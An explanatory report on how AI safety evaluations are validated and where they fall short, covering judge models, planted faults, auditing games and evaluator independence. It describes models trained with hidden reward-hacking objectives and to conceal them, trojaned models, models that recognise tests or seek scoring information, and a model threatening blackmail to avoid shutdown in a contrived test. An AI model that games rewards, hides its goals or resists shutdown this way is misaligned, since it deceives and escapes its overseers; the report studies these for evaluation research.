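This design covers longer exchanges, in which an application might fail only after several requests, while AILuminate judges one reply to one message. It also lets assessors consider what the user was trying to do. But testers write their own messages, so each application faces a different conversation, and one may look safer because its testers were less persistent. The assessors' labels can also be wrong. Two people can disagree about whether "you won't believe who comes back" is a spoiler, so ARIA needs a written standard and a measure of agreement as much as AILuminate does.

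### Checking a judge model against people

To validate a judge model, an organiser has human annotators label a sample of the same responses under the same written standard. The organiser then compares how often the annotators agree with each other and how often the judge agrees with them, both overall and for each type of case. The comparison is fair only if the judge's agreement is measured against individual annotators, as human agreement is.

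Huang and colleagues twice compared an AI judge with human annotators. Their benchmark contains 969 opening messages, based on real conversations with ChatGPT, and 3,147 checks of whether a reply breaks a particular rule in their code. The judge is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the first study, six people worked in pairs on 90 replies. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. With so few replies, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

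The second study used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and the overall figures were again close, at 82.2% for the judge and 86.7% for people. Individual rules looked very different:

| Rule against | People with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 with people | GPT-5.4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Artificially human speech | 75% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
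| Flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% |

People agreed about flattery on 18 of 20 replies, but Claude matched them only 70% of the time. Twenty replies are a small sample, but a third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also matched them only 65% of the time. Language models seem to find it hard to decide whether praise is excessive. An organiser who published only the overall agreement would hide this weakness, and a system that flatters its users could score higher or lower than it should.

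Huang and colleagues also had all three judges rescore the replies of all 26 models, plus three variants of one model. The rankings hardly changed between judges, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, but the violation rates differed. GPT-5.4 gave every model a higher violation rate than Claude Opus 4.6 did, by between 2.1 and 12.8 percentage points. A challenge that sets a pass mark, such as "no more than 30% violations", could therefore pass or fail the same system depending on the judge.

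Even the ranking is less secure when systems have similar scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had violation rates of 27.6% and 28.5% under the Claude judge, a gap of 0.9 points, and 34.7% and 41.2% under GPT-5.4, a gap of 6.5 points. Under Gemini, whose developer made neither model, the gap was 3.4 points. Judges may be more lenient towards models from their own company, although Huang and colleagues found that most of the apparent favouritism came from differences in how the judges treated any model with few violations. About four points of difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 remained for the Claude Opus models, and the data cannot show which judge was responsible.

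The wording of the standard also contributed to this. The researchers had revised their rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and another model may apply the same rules differently. This makes Claude the best judge for their purpose, but the result depends on the model as well as the written rules.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that write out their reasoning before answering can produce unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. Two judge models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3, applied a more detailed standard, scoring each text from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, with a score of 4 or more counted as unsafe. To validate the judges, three people scored 80 of the texts in the same way.

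| Text | Measure | People with each other | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Kappa for "unsafe" | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning | Correlation of scores | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Final answer | Kappa for "unsafe" | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Final answer | Correlation of scores | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Here the judges agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. The comparison is like for like, since both columns compare one annotator with one other, but it does not show that the judges were near perfect. If people's errors were independent, a judge that made no errors could reach a correlation with their scores of about 0.86 for the reasoning and 0.88 for the answers, so the actual judges fell between a typical person and an error-free judge.

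Li and colleagues' 1,600 scores come from only 80 texts, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. The twenty scores for each text are not independent, because a person who misreads the text may get several of them wrong. Many scores must also have been easy, since a request for help with credit card fraud, for example, raises no question of environmental safety. Because the researchers chose the texts to cover different kinds of failure, agreement could be higher or lower on the mix of texts that a judge would score in ordinary use.

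### One comparison worked through

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examines whether public collections of harmful requests are realistic enough to test AI systems. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 to judge responses on a five-level scale and counted the three worst levels as unsafe. To check the judge, three experts labelled 100 randomly chosen responses. The judge matched the majority of the experts on 90% of them (95% interval 83–95%), while pairs of experts agreed on 82% on average. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the judge surpassed the agreement between people and is a reliable substitute for them. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals.

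Both figures measure agreement on the same two-way label, safe or unsafe, so the number of categories does not explain the difference. But the judge's figure measures agreement with a majority, while the experts' figure measures agreement with one another, the same mismatch as in AMIDA13.

Under the independent-error model, experts who agree on 82% of cases are each right 90% of the time. A fourth expert, no better than the others, would match their majority on about 88% of responses, and a perfect judge on about 97%. The judge's 90% should therefore be compared with the fourth expert's 88%. In roughly three out of ten tests of 100 responses, the fourth expert would match the majority at least 90 times. Under the same model, the judge's score implies an accuracy of 92%, with an interval from 85% to 98%. That interval contains the experts' own 90%, so the data do not show whether the judge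 is better or worse than an expert.

This calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but part of the argument does not need that assumption. When three people give a yes/no label, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does. An average pairwise agreement of 82% therefore means that the experts were unanimous on 73 responses and split two to one on 27, because 73 plus a third of 27 is 82. Two of the three experts were in the majority in each split, so the average expert matched the majority on 73 plus 18 responses, or 91%, one point more than the judge. The experts had an advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority, but the judge was not clearly superior on this measure.

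The like-for-like figure would be the judge's average agreement with each expert separately. Golchin and Wetter do not report it, but their totals narrow it down. The judge missed the majority on ten responses. Let $k$ be the number of those misses that fell on responses where the experts had split. When the judge missed on a split, it still agreed with one expert, and when it missed on a unanimous response, it agreed with nobody. Its average agreement with the experts is then

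$$\frac{(63+k) + \tfrac{2}{3}(27-k) + \tfrac{1}{3}k}{100} = \frac{81 + \tfrac{2}{3}k}{100}$$

The figure is 81%, just below the experts' 82%, if all ten misses were on unanimous responses, and 87.7% if all ten were on splits. The second case is more plausible because responses that divide experts are probably harder for a judge too, but only the individual labels could show where the misses fell. A judge that contradicts three unanimous experts ten times in a hundred has some fault that the organiser should look into, while one that differs only on disputed cases may just be agreeing with the expert in the minority.

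The same experts and judge also labelled whether the details in each response would be useful in practice. The judge matched the majority on 94% of responses, and pairs of experts agreed on 77.3%. By the same arithmetic, the experts were unanimous on 66 responses, and the judge's average agreement with individual experts was at least 82.7%, however its misses were distributed. So on this second question, the judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other in this sample.

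Consistency alone, without better judgement, could explain that result. Golchin and Wetter report percent agreement instead of kappa because most responses fell into one class. If the majority had called 85 of the 100 responses unsafe, for example, a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 85% on safety, which is inside the reported interval. To know whether the judge could tell safe responses from unsafe ones, readers would need the share of unsafe responses it missed and the share of safe ones it flagged. An organiser needs those rates even more if unsafe responses are rare in the test.

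### Choosing what to score against

An organiser who expects people to disagree about harm can write a stricter policy, publish separate results for different groups of annotators, or test formally whether a judge model can stand in for a person. These options solve different problems, and an organiser may need more than one.

A fixed written policy makes results repeatable. If the policy states that changing the subject counts as a safe response, the annotators who objected to such responses in DICES no longer have to guess, and their agreement should rise. A fixed policy suits an organiser who wants to know whether a company follows its own published rules. But whoever writes the policy decides for everyone who disagrees with it, and high agreement shows only that annotators can follow it. Annotators applying the disclaimer rule in AILuminate could agree very closely about a reply that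 still harms the user with liver disease. Organisers who use a fixed policy should publish it with the results and record cases where annotators applied it correctly but thought it gave the wrong answer.

Reporting results by group shows disagreement that a pooled figure can hide. Suppose 60 people, 30 from each of two countries, label a reply as safe or unsafe. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other find it unsafe, the pooled figure is 50%, which describes neither group. An organiser could instead score every system against each group's majority labels. If the same system comes first both times, the disagreement does not affect which system a buyer should choose. Otherwise, the buyer can use the scores from the group that most resembles its own users.

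This needs many more annotators. With 30 people in a group, the standard error of each share is more than 8 percentage points, and an organiser who compares many groups on many replies will find some large differences by chance. Groups are also only a rough guide to individuals, as Oesterling and colleagues stress. A chatbot that serves both countries still has to reply, so somebody has to decide whose objection prevails. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive objections of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that an objection from any group is enough to flag a reply. That protects minorities from harm that the majority overlooks, but it would also make a system more likely to refuse harmless requests, and their one-sided rules cannot measure that effect.

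The *alternative-annotator test* addresses the narrower question of whether a judge model can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed it in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It needs at least three people who have labelled the same cases. The organiser leaves out each person in turn and checks, case by case, whether the judge or the omitted person is closer to the others' labels. Ties count for both. The judge wins against a person if its share of cases is significantly higher than the person's share minus a fixed allowance, and it passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

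This test would have avoided the mismatch in *Intent Laundering*, because the judge and the omitted person are compared with the same labels. The three experts' individual answers would have been enough to run it. The allowance exists because a judge model is cheaper than a person, and an organiser can set it higher when annotators are expensive. Suppose the judge is at least as close as a nurse on 80% of replies, and the nurse is at least as close as the judge on 88%. With an allowance of 15 percentage points and a few hundred replies, the judge could win even though the nurse did better. Passing the test therefore means that the judge is good enough given its lower cost, and a report that calls it "as good as a human" should state the allowance.

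The test also takes the annotators' standard as given, so a judge model that has learned their shared mistakes can pass. A judge that does well overall but fails on one kind of case, as Claude did with flattery, can also pass unless the organiser tests each rule separately, with enough labels for each.

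## Safety tasks in which the organiser knows the answer

An organiser can avoid relying on annotators for scoring by creating the property that systems have to find. Suppose the patients' association collects 300 replies that doctors consider sound, picks 150 at random and multiplies the dose in each by ten. It can then score systems against its list of altered replies, the *planted answers*, without asking a nurse. An organiser can likewise train a hidden fault into an AI model and challenge others to find it.

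Planting errors makes the labels of the altered replies certain, but the unaltered replies may still be mislabelled. If six of them contain a natural error that the doctors missed, a perfect detector of dangerous advice would flag those six, lose a point for each, and score 98% rather than 100%.

A bigger worry is that the altered replies may be unrealistic. A tenfold overdose may be much easier to spot than an ordinary dose that is dangerous for a user with liver disease, so a system could find all 150 altered replies and still miss most of the dangerous advice that chatbots give in practice.

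### Anthropic's blind auditing exercise

In an *alignment audit*, investigators try to find out whether a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend. They cannot easily measure their skill on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what there is to find. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise that solves this problem. A red team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

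The objective involved a *reward model*, a second AI model that imitates human judgement and scores a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude then exploited the other five too. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. The red team needed this check because training can fail or have unintended effects, so an organiser at first knows only what it tried to plant. The red team also trained Claude not to admit the reason for its behaviour.

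A strict information barrier kept the auditing teams from learning how the red team had trained the model. The teams received the model with varying levels of access, and all but one also received a representative sample of its training data. After the teams had carried out an open-ended investigation, the red team told them about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to explain what caused that behaviour and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause. The red team graded each report on whether it gave the exploitation of systematic errors in reward models as the cause, and whether it listed all 52 errors.

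Three of the four teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors there or ask the model what it knew about reward models. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention an overall time limit, but a single researcher on the best-performing team found the data after 90 minutes.

The only team that failed was the one without access to the training data. This is weak evidence that access mattered, because a single failure would fall on that team one time in four by chance. How the other three teams succeeded is stronger evidence, since they relied on documents that the fourth team could not see. But a fault that arises by accident may have no documents that explain it. Anthropic also makes this point, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

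The exercise was blinded but hardly external, since both sides worked largely within one company. It used only one model, and the auditors knew that something was wrong with it. Without an ordinary model for comparison, nobody could measure how often a team would report a hidden objective that wasn't there. Grading also took some judgement, even though the red team knew the answer. A grader has to decide whether "the model flatters whoever scores it" is close enough to the right explanation, which is harder than checking a list of 52 errors.

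### Working on the same model without blinding

Anthropic also studied eight auditing techniques more systematically (nine, according to another part of its announcement). The researchers knew what they were looking for, so this study was not blind, but it helps to explain the teams' success.

The best-performing team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, so the team's result is not clear evidence that the tool extracted a secret from the model.

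The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a strange answer. A search based on an omelette recipe with chocolate found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and the researchers confirmed that these caused the model to add chocolate by switching them on and off. An auditor who did not know the secret might still have overlooked them among the cooking features.

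In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B, together with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Making the original model write the user's next message had revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a third-person description of the assistant had done so in 11.4%. On the new model, both rates were close to zero.

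The researchers found a feature that was active when the new model exploited several quite different errors. They used a sparse autoencoder not trained on this model or its data, so the approach may work for auditors with less access than Anthropic's teams had. But they ran no new auditing game, and say they do not know whether the feature would have led a team to the answer. Because the model is public, anyone can try a technique on it, but it can no longer serve as a hidden test.

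### How the planting method affects the result

A larger set of models shows how much an audit can depend on the way the organiser trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations that displayed it, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

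The auditor was an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. Its most successful extra tool, in which another model writes many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

With this tool, the auditor succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall rate of 58.0% therefore implies that it succeeded only about 31% of the time on the models trained on conversations. An organiser who had planted every behaviour through documents would have concluded that the tool finds most hidden behaviours. Anthropic's 2025 exercise also used documents to teach its model about reward-model errors, which may have made the audit easier.

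Neither type of training necessarily resembles how faults develop by accident. The results are also not entirely blind, because the researchers knew the answers for 12 of the 56 models when they tuned their tools on them. Although the hidden behaviours were planted, the results depended on how a judge model scored free-text guesses.

### Tampered models in TrojAI

An organiser can avoid grading free text by asking only whether somebody has tampered with a model. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, set this task in a series of rounds from 2020. A *trojan* is a behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model and that only a particular trigger activates. For example, a model might classify road signs correctly except when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it.

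*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from small image classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, the organisers released some models with the answers and kept others for testing. Contracted research teams and outside entrants submitted their detectors in containers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these on machines with no network connection, so the teams saw neither the test models nor the answers.

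The main measure became the area under the curve, on which a detector that cannot distinguish tampered models from clean ones scores 0.5. Detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger reached 0.91 on image classifiers in the first round and 1.00 on language models in the April 2024 round.

The perfect score comes from only 12 test models. If six of them had trojans, a detector that misses one trojan in four would still have an 18% chance of finding all six. The organisers later tried the best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores on another 12 models, whose trojans worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar change had lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05.

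Many detectors that did well in their own round also did badly on the types of model used in other rounds. The organisers found this by running the entries from each of three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 on the models from the other two, though one group's later entries worked on a wider range of models. Adaptive reuse is an unlikely explanation for the failures. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, but secrecy kept them from tuning to particular test models. In the organisers' examples from the last of these rounds, detectors did not do much better on the regular test set than on a second hidden set.

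TrojAI had a counterpart to the six unaltered replies with natural errors. Reese and colleagues report that models nobody had tampered with can learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these can behave like trojans. When a detector flagged such a model, TrojAI counted it as a false alarm. That is correct if the aim is to detect tampering, but a buyer who wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model might well want the warning.

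In some later rounds, teams had to remove trojans instead of detecting them. For a tampered model, the score was the share of the trojan's success that the repair removed, multiplied by the share of the model's general ability that it preserved. For a clean model, only the preserved ability counted. The best average on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models was 0.52. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, only about 0.09 less than the best repair program.

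### AI-written text

For text, the known answer can be whether a person or a machine wrote it. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in which people and AI systems wrote summaries of groups of articles, and detectors had to identify the machine-written ones. The organisers knew where each summary came from, so they could score the detectors without annotators.

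Some text generators fooled most of the detectors, and some detectors recognised the output of almost every generator. A detector's score therefore depended heavily on which generators the organisers included, and a good result might not carry over to a new generator. Detectors improved over several rounds of testing. They may have become better in general, or their builders may have learned patterns specific to the generators in the pilot. A further round with generators that no detector team had seen would help distinguish these explanations. Summaries are also a narrow type of text, so a detector that works on them could fail on student essays or product reviews.

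### Deepfakes made for a test and deepfakes found online

The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–20 provides some of the clearest evidence on how realistic planted cases are, because its hidden test included both planted and natural ones. Facebook, now Meta, ran the challenge with several partners. Facebook's researchers filmed consenting, paid actors and swapped faces in some of the videos. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fake (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*).

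During the contest, teams could see their scores on 4,000 other clips made in the same way. The organisers then ran the final entries on 10,000 clips that no team had seen, half of them fake. Half of the 10,000 came from the organisers' own videos, with new actors and some new visual effects, and half came from the internet. The organisers knew which of their own clips were fake because they had made them. They had no such record for the internet clips, but accepted less certain labels to get more realistic cases.

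More than 2,000 teams took part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best accuracy was 82.56% on the public leaderboard and 65.18% on the final test, achieved by different models. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had been 37th.

The official ranking used *log loss*, which takes into account how confident a system is:

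$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the system gave to the correct answer for clip $i$. Lower is better, and a system that answers "50%" every time gets 0.69. The results for the top five show where the difficulty lay:

| Team | Public rank | Log loss on organisers' clips | Log loss on internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
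| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

On the organisers' clips, the winner did as well as a system that always assigns the correct answer a probability of 82%. On internet clips, the figure was 52%, and NTechLab's system did worse than one that always assigns 50%. The five systems performed well on clips of new actors, so tuning to the public leaderboard cannot explain most of the gap. They had mainly learned to recognise fakes like those the organisers made.

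Log loss makes the detectors look slightly worse than they were, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The best area under the curve on internet clips was 0.734, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Dolhansky and colleagues also found that models that did better on the organisers' clips tended to do better on internet clips. They reasonably conclude that training on their videos helps models detect real deepfakes, but someone who had seen only the scores on planted fakes would have expected much better results.

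*DFGC 2021* (2021), a report on a later contest, tested the top two models from the 2020 challenge. The models did even worse on the new contest's videos than on the internet clips. The contest videos included new types of fake, and some came from participants trying to fool detectors.

A recent contest had more stable results. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that teams received the test inputs only 24 hours before the deadline and could submit once. The organisers then ran the leading entries on a second test set that no team had seen, and the ranking barely changed. This is good evidence that no leading team had tuned its system to the first set. It does not show how well the detectors would do on fakes from another source, the kind on which the 2020 winners failed.

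Even perfectly realistic fakes would leave the problem of proportions. Half the clips in the 2020 test were fake, but Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that deepfakes may make up less than one in a million of the videos people share. They propose a rough correction to *precision*, the share of flagged videos that really are fake:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of fakes that the detector flags, $FP$ is the number of real videos that it flags by mistake, and $\alpha$ is the number of real videos per fake in ordinary use divided by the number per fake in the test. Suppose a detector faces 2,000 fakes and 2,000 real videos, and flags 1,800 of the fakes and 40 of the real ones. Its precision on the test is 98%. If real videos outnumber fakes by 100 to one in ordinary use, its precision falls to 31%. At a million to one, about one flagged video in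 22,000 would be a fake.

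## What a good blinded result leaves unknown about safety

Dangerous replies from a chatbot may also be rare, which makes them hard to find in a test. Suppose the patients' association puts 1,000 hidden questions to a new medical chatbot, and its nurses find no dangerous replies. The chatbot could still harm many people if enough patients rely on it.

### What zero failures can show

If a system fails on a share $p$ of cases and the cases are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

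$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. For 1,000 questions without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot answering a million questions a day would give 3,000 dangerous replies daily. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the association would need about 300,000 questions without a failure. Three nurses, each spending a minute per reply, would need 15,000 hours in total to review them. Even if a system never broke the rules, AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts could not put the bound below about 1 in 4,000.

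The association could reach 300,000 trials by asking 3,000 questions 100 times each, but those trials would not be independent. If the chatbot almost always fails on certain questions and almost never on the others, the repeats add very little. The association would have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 questions make the chatbot fail. Rewording the questions with a language model would help only a little more, because the new versions would test much the same knowledge.

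A better approach is to concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose 1% of users' questions concern drug doses for people with liver disease. If the chatbot answers 3,000 such questions without a failure, its failure rate on them is below about 0.1%, so they account for fewer than 1 failure per 100,000 questions of all kinds. That is the bound the association wanted, with a hundredth of the work. But it covers only this group of questions, not dangers that nobody thought to look for.

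### When the judge makes mistakes

Few organisers could pay nurses to read 300,000 replies, so most would use a judge model. Its mistakes matter more when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose 0.5% of a system's outputs are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. For 100,000 outputs, the expected results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
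| Judge flags | 450 | 2,985 | 3,435 |
| Judge passes | 50 | 96,515 | 96,565 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 3.4% of the outputs, almost seven times the true rate of harm, and about 87% of its flags are false.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. The *Rogan–Gladen correction* works backwards from the share of positive results. Let $\pi$ be the true share of harmful outputs, $s$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share $q = \pi s + (1-\pi)f$ of all outputs, and solving for $\pi$ gives

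$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.03435-0.03}{0.90-0.03} = 0.005$$

This recovers the true rate of 0.5% only because the example uses the correct value of $f$. If the organiser believes that the judge wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless outputs, the formula gives −0.08%, which the organiser would report as zero because a rate cannot be negative. If the organiser believes that the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of them, the estimate rises to 1.1%, more than twice the true rate. An error in $s$ changes the estimate much less. With $s$ at 80% instead of 90%, the estimate is 0.56%.

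An organiser who checks 1,000 harmless outputs by hand and finds 30 false flags can say only that $f$ is probably between 2% and 4%. Estimating $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 112,000 harmless outputs. The rate may also differ between systems, for example if the judge tends to flag frank medical language and one chatbot uses more of it.

The organiser can avoid the correction by having people review the flags. If nurses check all 3,435 flagged outputs and make no mistakes, they confirm 450 as harmful. They can then read a random 1,000 of the 96,565 outputs that the judge passed, and will probably find nothing harmful. If so, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 290 of the passed outputs are harmful, which puts the true rate for the whole set between 0.45% and about 0.74%. The nurses will have read fewer than 4,500 outputs. This works as long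 as they recognise the harm.

### Whether the test resembles real use

Better counting cannot help if the organiser measured the wrong thing. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, and asking what the researchers measured and which claims their measurements support. She gives the example of a biology paper that finds less of a protein in treated cells and concludes that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster.

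Similarly, safe answers to 1,000 single questions support a claim only about single questions. Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.1% of these but on 2% of long conversations, where it gradually loses track of the user's illnesses. If 30% of real use consists of long conversations, the overall failure rate is 0.67%, nearly seven times the rate measured on single questions. Keeping the questions secret would not correct this underestimate. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that organisations often rely on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short tests, which reveal little about how a system performs in the real world. They want evaluation to continue while the system is in use.

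The gap can be wider for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in a 200-step task. A test that scores isolated steps would make it look very safe. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, conclude from a workshop that many current methods are a poor fit for systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, give the early example of Devin, a coding agent that did impressively on a software benchmark. People who tried it found that it failed unexpectedly with some tools and got stuck producing faulty code. This is only an anecdote about one old product, but it shows that a capable system can still be unreliable.

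Unrealistic tests can also exaggerate danger. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. The UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this type for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Defenders of these tests reply that they are meant to show what a model can do in particular circumstances. That is a fair defence, but the result cannot show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

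### Whether the organiser tested the right version

A chatbot combines a model with instructions, filters and tools, and the developer may change any of these soon after the test. The enclave system that Schnabl and colleagues built can prove that a customer is using the same weights the organiser tested, but a developer could keep the weights and weaken the filter. In AILuminate, adding a filter raised two models by a grade, so removing one could presumably lower a model's grade.

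Retesting after every change would be expensive, and most changes probably make little difference, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) requires a developer to publish a new report before releasing a "substantially modified" version of a leading model. The largest developers will still decide for themselves when a modification is substantial, but from 2028 they also have to publish how they decide.

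### Whether the testers tried hard enough

When a model refuses to help testers with a dangerous task, or tries and fails, a more skilled or patient user might still get useful help from it. Evaluators call the effort to bring out everything a model can do *elicitation*. A hidden test set does not improve elicitation, and can make it harder if the organiser allows each system only one run with standard settings.

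One remedy is to give evaluators more access than users will have. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older forum post, suggests sharing a version of the model that has no safety filters and hasn't been trained to avoid harmful answers, and ideally letting evaluators train it further. If evaluators still can't get dangerous help from the model, users with less access probably can't either. The post recommends even deeper access for judging what could happen if somebody stole the weights, since a thief could retrain the model.

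*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes several levels of access to a model. Evaluators with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of the model's internal activity or the probabilities behind its word choices, and *white-box* access lets them examine and alter everything. The paper compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of looking inside a model, because researchers are still learning to interpret what they see there. In the auditing exercise at Anthropic, for instance, searching the training data worked as well as the team's tool for examining the model's internal activity.

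More access may also help with models that recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever it recognises a test and differently once people are using it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents have also looked for information about how a test would score them. If a system behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, even 300,000 clean results show only how it behaves in tests.

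Researchers disagree about how far this undermines current evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who warns that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond that task. But he also says it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside test settings.

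### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An outside evaluator may have its own reasons to please the developer. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August 2026 investigation of a security incident involving the company's agents, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of METR's staff also have close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

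In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. An unfavourable report could put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk, though this does not mean that its evaluators will be lenient.

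Experts with no ties to AI companies are hard to find. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent checks on these companies, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably had contact with the companies. Requiring experts to disclose their ties is therefore more realistic than requiring them to have none, at least for now.

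Developers also influence what evaluators can examine and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, five working days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then received only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 working days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Evaluators who lack the time to run a test set properly may leave most of it unused, however well it has been kept secret.

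The METR investigation shows that a developer can set the terms and still be cooperative. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, and its own inquiry and planned remedies were out of scope. But after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days on its premises instead of the planned two. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened its report.

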